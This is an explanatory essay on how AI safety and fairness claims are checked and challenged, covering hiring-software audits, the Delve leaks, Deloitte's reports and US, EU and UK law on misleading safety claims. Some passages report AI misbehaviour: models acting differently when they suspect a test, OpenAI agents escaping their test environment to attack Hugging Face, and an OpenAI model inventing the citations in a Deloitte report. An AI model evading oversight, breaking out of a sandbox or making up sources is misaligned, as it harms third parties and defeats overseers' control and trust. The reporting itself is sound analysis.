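A test that finds no dangerous answers proves little when such answers are rare. If the medicines chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one in 10,000 ordinary questions, a tester would need to ask about 30,000 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Skilled red-teamers can find dangerous answers with fewer questions by concentrating on likely weak spots, but they may guess wrong about where those are.

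Recent models also often consider that they may be being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that AI agents are getting harder to oversee. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that the company reports how often its newest model suspects a test but says little about how much that suspicion changes the model's behaviour.

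Once a product is on sale, the developer can add evidence from ordinary use. Pharmacists could review a random sample of customers' conversations each month, with names removed, and count the dangerous answers. They would need a large sample to find rare errors, but they would be checking questions that customers actually ask.

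## What happens when a safety claim is publicly challenged?

Outsiders sometimes check a safety claim uninvited. They may compare a company's announcement with the report it is based on, obtain data that the first examiner never saw, or look up the references. Since 2021, they have publicly challenged two sellers of hiring software, a compliance-software start-up, a global consultancy and an AI developer.

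### HireVue's announcement

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants on recorded interviews and online games. EPIC's *In re HireVue* describes a complaint in which EPIC, an American privacy group, accused the company of falsely denying that it used facial recognition. In January 2021, after facing such criticism, HireVue (2021) announced that an auditor it had hired, ORCAA, had concluded that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". ORCAA is a consultancy founded by Cathy O'Neil, who wrote a well-known book on the harm that algorithms can do.

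HireVue changed one word of the quoted sentence, which comes from ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), replacing "The" in "The assessments" with its own name. ORCAA was referring to a group of ready-made tests for students and other early-career applicants, so the change makes a finding about one product read like a finding about all of them. ORCAA had stated that its work "was not a comprehensive audit" and left out the custom tests HireVue builds for individual clients. HireVue's announcement did mention which tests ORCAA had examined, but called them "a representative use case", although ORCAA had described them as "not necessarily common or representative".

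ORCAA did much of its work by asking HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical applicants how the software could fail. It then worked with HireVue to rank their concerns and list ways to deal with them. It also reviewed documents on how HireVue tests its models. According to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), ORCAA did not look at the code or the training data, though HireVue said it had not limited the auditors' access.

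An audit of this kind can still find a fault. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score, and analysis prompted by the audit showed that the rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because of very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue closed the gap by scoring those answers automatically, but the affected applicants may not have done any better, since the software may give short answers low scores. ORCAA also relied on HireVue's own account of which fixes were complete.

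Most of the criticism was about the announcement. In an article that Low (2021) reposted, a writer who had read the audit accused HireVue of using a partial quotation and misleading phrasing to suggest that ORCAA had broadly verified that there was no bias. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of a firm that monitors AI for bias, told The Markup that turning ORCAA's "very thoughtful analysis" into marketing undermined the whole field.

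HireVue replied that it had made the report public and that its announcement specified the scenario. Both points are fair, and critics could not have made their comparison without the published report. HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, added that ORCAA had asked to study a single use case, and that the one they chose overlapped substantially with the tests most applicants take. ORCAA gave a different account of the choice, saying it had encouraged HireVue to pick a "challenging" case that would raise hard questions about fairness.

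The episode seems to have done HireVue little harm. In April 2021, the company released a second voluntary audit, in which Landers Workforce Science had found "no weaknesses that critically undermine HireVue's approach" (HireVue, 2021). *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) reports that by May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 and eight of the ten largest American federal agencies were using HireVue's algorithms. The company did stop analysing applicants' faces, which Fortune (2021) reported together with the first audit. But HireVue and ORCAA both say the change began before that audit, so the audit did not prompt it.

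### pymetrics and the jobs inside the average

pymetrics screens applicants by how they play a set of online games. It advertised that it removed bias from every model before use, so that each one would satisfy the four-fifths rule, and in 2020 it paid for a much deeper audit than HireVue's to back this up.

pymetrics's contract with Northeastern University set the price of the audit at $104,465, in three instalments. The company could read a draft 30 days before publication and ask the auditors to remove trade secrets, but it could not edit the findings. If the audit found problems, pymetrics could start fixing them and have the report describe the fixes. In *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson has published the contract, the budget, the non-compete agreement he signed as lead auditor and all but one section of the final report. Few buyers of any audit can see this much about its terms.

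For *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues read the company's source code and tried to trick it into approving a biased model by feeding it deliberately skewed data. They failed, and concluded that pymetrics had "passed this audit", subject to stated limits. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, a later paper by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, sets out those limits. The auditors did not examine whether the company's games predict how well people do a job, or how the company re-checks models already in use. They had also agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the later paper, which looks awkward, though the paper states that they did not write or alter the results.

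The company's chief executive, Frida Polli, made a broader claim. The Wall Street Journal's *AI Could Cut Hiring Biases as Companies Make Push to Find Workers* (2022) reports her as saying that Northeastern's experts had audited the algorithms "to ensure they don't inadvertently discriminate".

In May 2026, Bommasani and colleagues published contrary evidence from about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics had screened between December 2018 and December 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which looked acceptable. But among individual positions with enough data, 10.6% had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a gap larger than chance would explain. Those positions received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, the equivalent figures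 were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications.

The 2020 audit could still have been correct. pymetrics tested each new model on a separate group of past players, typically more than 10,000, with equal numbers from each ethnic group. A model might recommend 50% of the white players and 45% of the Black players in that group, a ratio of 0.90. But the people who later apply for a particular warehouse job may play differently. If the model recommends 50% of the white applicants and 35% of the Black applicants, the ratio is 0.70. The Northeastern team checked that the test on past players worked and left results among actual applicants out of scope, while Polli's broader description covers both.

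The new study has limits too. A low ratio does not prove that an employer broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell which applicants would have been good at the jobs, or what employers finally decided. More than 60% of applicants had not stated that they belonged to any of the four racial groups in the study.

*Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment. The rest of the headline describes "over 25% of Black applicants" as "tainted by bias", which misstates the result by treating a share of applications (25.9%) as a share of applicants. Nobody knows how many of the people who sent those applications missed out on a job because of the software.

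No penalty appears to have followed, and the seller now describes its tools, if anything, more boldly. pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* summarises an audit that BABL AI carried out in July 2025 under New York's law, using 2024 data. Black applicants had the highest selection rate that year, and every ratio was above 0.91. The summary concludes that the company's tools are "fair and unbiased". BABL AI's report, attached to the same document, states that the audit did not certify the model as "bias-free". The newer figures may reflect a real improvement, but they pool many jobs together, so they would look much the same if individual jobs still had the problem.

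### Delve and the leaked reports

Delve, founded in 2023, sells software that takes companies through security and privacy audits such as SOC 2. It promised to cut the process from the usual months to days, with AI agents gathering the evidence. Investors valued it at $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

In December 2025, a few hundred of Delve's clients received an email saying that their confidential audit reports had leaked through a Google spreadsheet that anyone could open. It also alleged that the reports were fraudulent. Staff at several clients compared notes, and in March 2026 one of them published the results in *Delve* under the pseudonym DeepDelver (2026), with links to the spreadsheet and the leaked reports.

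DeepDelver alleges that Delve gave clients minutes of board meetings that never happened, the same ten risks for every risk assessment, and a public "trust page" of security measures that was complete before the client had done any work. The page for DeepDelver's own company listed a penetration test, although the company had only run a vulnerability scan. The most serious allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself, and that firms in India, operating through American shell companies, signed them without checking.

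Analytics Drift gives the best-known figure, that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were 99.8% identical. Auditors reuse standard wording, however, so even honest reports on two small software companies could share much of their text. Identical accounts of what the auditor tested and found would be much harder to explain, as would conclusions written before the client handed over its evidence.

DeepDelver is an anonymous, dissatisfied customer, but published files that others could examine and admits some unflattering things. DeepDelver's company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, because rewriting them would have taken a week. It also ignored the low price, which was a warning sign. Delve first asked for $15,000 and came down to $6,000, including an ISO 27001 certification and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole fee had gone to the penetration testers, they would have earned $30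 an hour. Gujarat's pollution auditors also charged less than the work should have cost.

Delve disputes the allegations. It describes itself as an "automation platform" and says that independent auditors issue the final reports. Inc. reports that Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. Development Corporate describes later leaks, including screenshots of an internal channel called "Project Audit Automation" and a tool called "Selin's Report Generator", apparently named after Delve's co-founder Selin Kocalar. If genuine, the screenshots suggest that Delve drafted reports, but they don't show what an auditor did with the drafts. Accorp, one of the audit firms that DeepDelver names, has denied any affiliation with Delve.

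The consequences came within weeks. Inc. reports that Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x, three of Delve's prominent customers, announced that they were moving to its rivals. Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. Hills's *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* reports that Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, said it had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has 'parted ways' with Y Combinator* notes that Insight Partners, another investor, deleted posts about its investment and then restored the main one.

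On 4 April, Delve said that cybersecurity and forensic investigations had kept it from commenting earlier, Infinity Compliance reports. It offered all customers a free new audit and penetration test, and Kocalar said, "We are not going anywhere". In August, Delve still claimed on its website to have more than 1,500 customers, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*. By early December 2026, no court or regulator appeared to have ruled on the allegations.

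The case is only indirect evidence about AI assurance. DeepDelver's allegations mainly concern SOC 2, though some involve security and privacy rules. Delve also advertised support for ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, but that does not show how many AI certificates it helped to produce or whether any were false. The case is relevant to AI because the arrangement is the same. A software firm prepares the client's evidence and introduces an auditor, the client wants the document quickly, and the customers who rely on it see only a logo. If the allegations are true, this arrangement failed for hundreds of SOC 2 reports, even though SOC 2 is older and better established than any AI assurance scheme. A buyer whose supplier used Delve for ISO/IEC 42001 would have good reason to ask the certifier what it examined itself.

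### Deloitte's invented references

Deloitte sells advice on what it calls trustworthy AI. In 2025 the Australian government paid the firm about A$440,000 for an assurance review of a computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist, including a book attributed to a colleague. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

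In October the government published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. According to the Associated Press, the department said the review's substance and recommendations had not changed. That may be right, because a consultant can reach a sound conclusion and then use an AI system to add the footnotes. But readers of an assurance review use its references to see which conclusions rest on evidence.

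A month later, a news site in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador found false citations in a health-workforce plan that the province had bought from Deloitte for about C$1.6 million. Deloitte's Canadian firm stood by its recommendations and said it had used AI only for a small number of citations.

In these cases, Deloitte failed to take precautions that any responsible-AI adviser would recommend to a client, such as having a person check the AI system's output. The cases do not show that Deloitte gives bad advice about AI, and neither report was a test of an AI model's safety. The direct cost to Deloitte was tiny relative to its annual revenue of about US$70 billion.

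### "Not a safe AI company"

Anthropic has built much of its reputation on safety, and has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who take the dangers seriously should be among those building it. On 18 November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The signers included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

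The argument is mainly about Anthropic's conduct. The statement accuses the company of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the company's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to unilaterally pause development.

That decision is documented, and it is fair evidence that a voluntary promise may not bind the company that made it. The slogan is harder to assess because "not a safe AI company" could mean that Anthropic's models are dangerous, that it takes fewer precautions than its rivals, or that nobody can currently build such systems safely. A dropped commitment does little to support the second reading without a comparison with other developers. The number of signatures doesn't settle the matter either, because the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, and may have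 had very different reasons for signing.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but wants laws that require risk assessments and outside testing and let governments block risky training. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The announcement came 12 days after the critics' statement, but Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and the timing alone does not show that the critics prompted it. It was too early to tell whether Anthropic had lost any customers or investors because of the statement.

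### Who noticed, and what it cost

| Company | Who raised the problem | What they worked from | Visible cost by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HireVue | Journalists and people in the auditing trade | The published audit and the announcement | Bad press |
| pymetrics | University researchers | Data that pymetrics gave them | Bad press |
| Delve | Staff at its clients | Leaked files and their own accounts | Prominent customers and the backing of Y Combinator |
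| Deloitte | An academic and a local news site | The published reports | Part of one fee |
| Anthropic | Researchers and public figures | The company's statements and conduct | None yet apparent |

No regulator or accreditation body appears to have found any of these problems first. The Australian department that paid for Deloitte's report published it without noticing the false references.

Delve suffered the most, although nobody has proved the allegations against it. One likely reason is that companies bought SOC 2 reports through Delve to show their own customers, and the reports lost much of their value as soon as those customers doubted them. Employers mainly use HireVue to get through thousands of applications, which the software can still do after bad publicity. The accusations also differed in gravity, since misquoting a real audit is much less serious than inventing one. If the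 first explanation is right, exposure is a greater risk for companies that sell certificates than for companies that sell products carrying them.

These cases can't show how common misconduct is. For example, five scandals could come from a market where 50 of 1,000 sellers mislead buyers and outsiders catch one in ten of those sellers, or from a market where 500 of 1,000 do and outsiders catch one in a hundred. Estimating the rate would require examining a random sample of sellers, including those nobody has accused.

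Exposed cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Readers can check a reference in a public report within minutes, but the contents of a confidential audit may never become public. Apart from the leak at Delve, the critics worked from material that the companies or their clients had released. A seller that publishes nothing is therefore unlikely to appear in a list like this one, however poor its work.

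### Do accusations discourage honesty?

Companies already have reasons not to look for problems. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often lost business because lawyers feared an audit would find a problem their client could not fix, and then "we have lost plausible deniability". Publicity adds to this fear. pymetrics opened its code to one group of academics and its data to another, and the second group's results led to headlines about racial bias. Rival vendors that shared nothing avoided such headlines. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their study may discourage other vendors from volunteering data, or from recording applicants' race at all.

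How serious this risk is depends on what the critics attack. HireVue could have avoided most of the criticism by quoting ORCAA's sentence in full, including its scope. Such criticism targets the description of an audit rather than the audit itself, and it didn't stop HireVue from releasing another audit three months later. But a company can avoid criticism of a bad result only by not collecting the data or by keeping it private. In New York, some employers paid for bias audits and then declined to publish them.

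Critics can reduce the harm by stating who supplied the evidence and by reporting the results accurately, which the headline about "tainted" applicants failed to do. But if Bommasani and colleagues had kept quiet to protect future access, employers would still be relying on the reassuring average. The team suggests that lawmakers consider making hiring-software vendors give researchers access to their data, as the European Union already requires of the largest online platforms. Cooperating would then no longer put a vendor at a disadvantage.

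## What can the law do about false safety claims?

Regulators can order a company to stop exaggerating its safety work, and can sometimes make it pay money. They mostly use general rules on misleading advertising, which apply to a "Safe AI" badge much as they apply to claims about other products.

### The American test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a law against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under its long-standing test, restated in FTC (2016), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is *material*, meaning that it would probably affect what they do.

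The FTC does not have to prove that the seller meant to mislead anyone. If a claim is aimed at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. For the medicines chatbot, that means someone like the pharmacy manager, not an AI researcher who knows how little a badge can mean. A claim can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable customers.

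Materiality would rarely be in doubt for a claim about dangerous doses, because the FTC normally treats claims about health and safety as material.

A second rule covers *substantiation*, the evidence a seller must hold before making an objective claim. According to the FTC, such a claim implies that the seller has a reasonable basis for it, and a seller without one breaks the law. Suppose the developer advertises in May that fewer than one in a thousand of its chatbot's answers are dangerous, but doesn't test this until July. Even if the July test confirms the claim, the developer had no reasonable basis for it in May.

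How much evidence the seller needs depends on the claim. According to the FTC, an advertiser that states or implies it has a certain kind of evidence, as in "tests prove", must have that evidence. For other claims, the agency considers factors including how much harm a false claim could do, what the evidence would cost and what experts would expect. A false claim about the chatbot could lead to someone being poisoned, and testing it with a thousand questions costs little. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* explicitly requires competent and reliable scientific evidence for claims about a product's safety features.

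### "Independently audited", "bias-free" and "safe AI"

Here is how the two rules might apply if the developer used each phrase to advertise the chatbot.

| Phrase | What the manager would probably infer | Evidence the developer would need | Vaguer wording that might escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Independently audited" | An outsider examined this chatbot and found it satisfactory | A finished audit by an outsider, covering the version on sale | "We work with leading experts" |
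| "Bias-free" | It serves every group equally well | Tests on all the relevant groups that found no meaningful difference | "We are committed to fairness" |
| "Safe AI" | It almost never recommends a dangerous dose | Tests of its dosing answers, with a very low error rate | "AI you can trust" |

"Independently audited" is a claim like "tests prove", since the developer is advertising the evidence itself. The phrase would be false if another department of the same company did the audit, but probably not just because the developer paid, as clients pay for most commercial audits. If an independent audit found problems, as a New York bias audit can, the phrase would be literally true, but the FTC could argue that leaving out the result misled people. No court appears to have decided that question for an AI audit.

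"Bias-free" is the riskiest of the three for a seller because it is absolute. One well-measured gap between groups is enough to disprove it.

"Safe AI" is the hardest claim to challenge. American law doesn't require sellers to have evidence for *puffery*, which the ANA (2024), a trade association for advertisers, describes as obvious hyperbole and other claims that nobody can measure. The developer could argue that "safe" has no agreed meaning, or that it referred to content filtering. But the ANA warns that the same words can be puffery in one context and an objective claim in another. For example, "Safe AI" is probably puffery on a conference banner, but it looks much more like a claim about doses when it appears beside a picture of a parent measuring out medicine.

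Calling a safety claim an opinion gives only limited protection. Under the FTC's policy on deception, an opinion can still be unlawful if the person giving it does not hold it, or if the seller misrepresents its basis or the person's qualifications. For example, a consultant who writes "in our opinion, this chatbot is safe" after reading only three policy documents implies that the opinion is based on more than those documents.

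### Cases against sellers of seals

The closest precedents are about privacy and the environment. In 2014 the FTC brought a case against TRUSTe, whose privacy seal Edelman had studied eight years earlier. TRUSTe said on its website that it checked certified companies every year. The FTC alleged that it had skipped this annual check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe replied that the missed checks were fewer than 10% of those due and involved clients with multi-year contracts. It settled for $200,000, less than $200 for each missed check, and agreed not to misrepresent its process again.

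The FTC compared TRUSTe's promises with its actions, so it did not have to show that any certified website was untrustworthy. A regulator could do the same with an AI certifier that promised quarterly tests, without having to define "safe" or measure a model's behaviour.

In two smaller cases, the certifier did less checking. In 2010 the FTC settled with ControlScan, which sold privacy and security seals that displayed the current date. The company did not review the sites daily and, for some seals, had verified very little. In 2011 the FTC settled with the seller of "Tested Green", an environmental certificate. The FTC alleged that the seller had charged more than 100 customers either $189.95 or $549.95 and had tested none of them. The seller also owned two organisations that supposedly endorsed the certificate.

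### Cases about what AI products can do

Regulators have also challenged specific claims about AI products. The FTC brought the first four cases in the table, and the Texas attorney general brought the last.

| Seller | Claim | Allegation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv, security scanners (2024) | Its AI detects weapons and ignores harmless items | Scanners missed weapons in schools, including a seven-inch knife used in a stabbing, and were set off by laptops and water bottles | Some schools could cancel their contracts |
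| IntelliVision, facial recognition (2024) | "Zero gender or racial bias" | It lacked the evidence, and had trained on images of about 100,000 people, not the millions it advertised | It must test before making such claims |
| Workado, detector of AI-written text (2025) | 98% accuracy | An independent test found 53% accuracy on general text | It must hold evidence for its claims and notify customers |
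| accessiBe, website software (2025) | Its AI makes any website meet accessibility guidelines | Basic features such as menus and headings still failed, and some "independent" reviews were not independent | $1 million payment |
| Pieces Technologies, summaries of patient records (2024) | Fewer than one "severe hallucination" per 100,000 | The figure was probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals | It must explain how it calculates such figures or hire an independent auditor |

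All five companies settled, so no court tested the evidence, and a settlement is not an admission. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said the attorney general's announcement misrepresented the agreement. Evolv said the inquiry concerned its past marketing, not whether its scanners were useful.

The claims in these cases were unusually easy to check. Workado gave a percentage, IntelliVision said "zero", and accessiBe promised compliance with a published guideline. But a precise claim can require a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that its rate of severe errors is below one in 100,000, the figure Pieces advertised, a company would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors. A rival that advertised "highly accurate" summaries would have needed far less evidence, and the attorney general might never have noticed it. Enforcement can therefore push sellers towards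 vaguer language, which leaves buyers with less information.

Most of the companies in the table paid nothing. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, and in 2021 the Supreme Court removed one of its main ways to obtain refunds. The FTC can seek penalties from a company that breaks an earlier order, or one that knew the FTC had already ruled the practice unlawful. Notices like the one on substantiation help establish that knowledge. The FTC sent that notice to about 670 companies in 2023, but they mainly sold health products such as supplements.

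### When a supplier answers for its client

The consultancy in the medicines example never spoke to the pharmacy manager, but it can still be liable under American law if it supplied the *means and instrumentalities* of deception. In an early case, decided in 1922, Winsted Hosiery had sold underwear labelled with terms such as "natural merino", although some of it was only 10% wool. Retailers knew what the labels meant but shoppers did not, and the Supreme Court let the FTC order the manufacturer to stop.

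The FTC used the same idea against TRUSTe, which had given clients privacy policy wording that described TRUSTe as a non-profit. TRUSTe became a for-profit company in 2008 but kept recertifying clients that still used the old wording. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented from this part of the case because the wording had been true when TRUSTe supplied it.

The FTC has since narrowed its approach. In 2024 it accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of giving customers the means to deceive, because one of its tools could produce an unlimited number of detailed product reviews from very little information. The resulting order stopped Rytr from offering the tool. Two of the five commissioners dissented, arguing in part that the FTC had not shown anyone using the tool to post a fake review. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled the order. It concluded that the complaint had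 not established a violation, and that a product is not unlawful merely because a customer could misuse it.

The reversal helps honest examiners. It would make little sense, for example, to blame ORCAA for an accurate report that HireVue then misquoted. But the "Safe AI" badge looks more like Winsted's label than Rytr's software, because the consultancy chose the wording and the developer's only use for the badge is to show it to buyers. The same FTC leadership that cancelled Rytr's order also finalised one against Workado in August 2025, so it was still willing to pursue companies for their own false claims.

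Many cases fall between an auditor issuing an accurate report and issuing a misleading badge. The auditor might approve a client's press release, or see its own logo on an untested product and do nothing. Its defence weakens the more it knows about a misleading claim and contributes to it. Certifiers can protect themselves by writing the exact sentence a client may use, searching for misuse, and withdrawing the certificate from clients that ignore a warning.

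Injured people have sometimes sued certifiers directly. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeal court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* for negligence in endorsing them with the magazine's seal. A closer parallel to ISO/IEC 42001 is a European case in which the certifier TÜV Rheinland had audited the quality system of a French company that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that such a certifier has no general duty to inspect the products, but must act if evidence suggests that they break the rules. The German patient whose case led to the ruling lost, but French courts later found TÜV Rheinland negligent. An AI certifier that examined only procedures could face similar arguments about what it should have noticed.

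### Developers' safety statements in 2026

In 2026, American authorities began to question what AI developers tell the public about their precautions. These disputes are closer to safety-washing than the earlier product cases were, because they are about the care a company took.

On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over possible risks to consumers (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agency also planned to request information from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The headline *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) names METR alongside the two companies as a subject of the probe. But investigators often request documents from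 outsiders with useful information, so the planned request does not imply that METR did anything wrong.

The FTC sent its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports, citing an unnamed source, that each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked for marketing materials as well as documents about security incidents and safeguards. With both sets of documents, investigators could compare what each company claimed with what it knew at the time. The source also said that demands to third-party AI organisations would follow. By early December, the FTC did not appear to have accused any of these organisations of breaking the law.

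Also on 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia separately sued OpenAI. They allege that it misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failed to disclose known risks, including that the chatbot can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage self-harm. The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want limits on self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

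*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect". The second phrase hints at a possible defence. If OpenAI warned users prominently enough that ChatGPT makes mistakes, it can argue that no reasonable user expected it to be free of them. The states can reply that a general warning about mistakes does not tell parents that the chatbot might encourage self-harm. Two other governments had already sued OpenAI, Florida in June and the Canadian province of British Columbia in September.

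California followed on 16 November with a case about OpenAI's internal testing. In July, OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. It alleges that these assurances were misleading because OpenAI broke its own policies and missed signs of the escape. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer.

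A company's promise to monitor its tests is easier to judge than a promise that its AI is safe, because a court can check the logs to see who was watching. But California could win its lawsuit against OpenAI without a ruling on the company's safety statements. The state also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), and that claim concerns danger to the public and does not depend on anyone having been misled.

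All these allegations are unproven. California makes its allegations "on information and belief", a legal phrase for things a party believes but has not confirmed firsthand. By early December 2026, no court appeared to have decided any of the state cases on the merits. If a court rules on OpenAI's assurances, its reasoning could also matter to consultancies and certifiers, because they make similar statements about monitoring and testing.

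### Badges in the EU and the UK

European consumer law bans some practices outright, so a regulator does not have to prove that they influenced anyone. Sellers may not display a trust or quality mark without authorisation, or claim that a public or private body has approved a product when it has not. A developer that put BSI's mark on an uncertified chatbot would break the first rule, and one that advertised approval by ISO would break the second.

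Neither rule covers the badge in the medicines example, which the consultancy designed and authorised the developer to use. A regulator would have to show that the badge was misleading under the EU's general test, which also requires that a practice be likely to change an average consumer's decision.

The EU closed this gap for sustainability labels with a 2024 directive that applies from 27 September 2026. A company may display such a label only if a public authority established it or it is based on a certification scheme. The scheme must be open to all traders on fair terms, consult experts when it sets its requirements, and have a procedure for withdrawing the label. A competent third party, independent of both the scheme's owner and the trader, must monitor compliance. The directive also bans environmental claims about a whole product that are true of only one part. The consultancy would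 have to meet these label requirements if the chatbot's badge said "Green AI", but they don't apply to a badge that says "Safe AI".

A label for "fair" or "ethical" AI could arguably still fall under the directive, which covers labels about social as well as environmental characteristics and gives equal treatment as an example of a social one. It would be odd for the law to regulate a fairness badge more strictly than a badge for avoiding overdoses, and the argument seems to be untested.

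The UK also bans unauthorised trust marks but has no equivalent of the EU's new rules on sustainability labels. Its advantage is faster enforcement, because since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has no longer needed to go to court. It can decide for itself that a company broke consumer law and fine it up to £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The first cases it opened under these powers, in November 2025, concerned online pricing.

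As in Gujarat, the deterrent depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose the badge earns a small consultancy an extra £50,000 in profit and the maximum fine is £300,000. The threat of a fine outweighs that profit only if the consultancy thinks its chance of receiving the maximum is above one in six. With no published case against an AI certifier, it might reasonably think the chance is much lower.

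The UK's Advertising Standards Authority cannot fine anyone, but anyone can complain to it. The advertiser must then produce documents that support its objective claims. The authority has applied this rule to firms that accredited training courses. It publishes its rulings, so a competitor can obtain a public ruling by writing a complaint. A firm that ignores a ruling may lose advertising space.

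### Claims between businesses

Most AI assurance is sold by one business to another, and many consumer laws do not cover such sales. The EU's bans on unsupported trust marks and sustainability labels protect consumers, as do the fines that UK regulators can impose directly. If a developer made a safety claim only to a pharmacy chain, the claim would fall under separate rules on misleading business advertising, which UK authorities enforce through the courts. If the chain's customers could see the developer's safety badge, consumer law might apply as well.

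The same problem affects AI-literacy training. A company that told employers the EU's AI-literacy duty requires a certificate would be misstating the law, but its customers would be businesses, so the strongest consumer rules might not help them.

American law is more generous to business buyers, because the FTC treats small businesses as consumers. This matters because organisations, rather than individuals, bought most of the products in the earlier table. In November 2026 the FTC accused Toast, which sells software to restaurants, of misleading subscribers about the strength of its customer service (Appel, 2026, *Toast misled subscribers about strength of customer service, FTC alleges*). State laws vary. In Texas, for example, a business with assets of $25 million or more cannot sue under the state's main consumer protection law. A careful certifier that loses customers to a rival's false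 advertising can also sue the rival under the federal Lanham Act, but it must show that the false claim harmed its business.

Securities law protects investors from false claims. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. The same rules would apply to a company that lied to investors about its safety work, even if its shares were not publicly traded. The rules become stricter when a company sells shares to the public, as Anthropic was preparing to do in late 2026. Investors can then sue over a materially false statement in the offering documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. But American courts often dismiss general statements about ethics or compliance as puffery, and securities law offers no remedy to people who are harmed but aren't investors,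 such as a patient who took the wrong dose.

Contract law may help the pharmacy manager most, because the manager can define "safe" before buying. The contract could entitle the chain to a refund if pharmacists find more than one dangerous answer in an agreed set of 1,000 questions, and require the developer to repeat the test after each update. The chain would then not need a regulator to act. A seller's standard contract usually limits the buyer's remedies instead. It may state that the buyer did not rely on any advertising, and cap compensation at a year's fees.

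In England, a buyer that signed because of a false statement can also claim damages unless the seller proves it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. This is much like the American substantiation rule, but the buyer can use it without waiting for a regulator. Large buyers can negotiate these terms more easily than a single pharmacy can. The contract also binds only the companies that signed it, which usually leaves out the consultancy that issued the badge.

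### No public action against a seller of AI assurance

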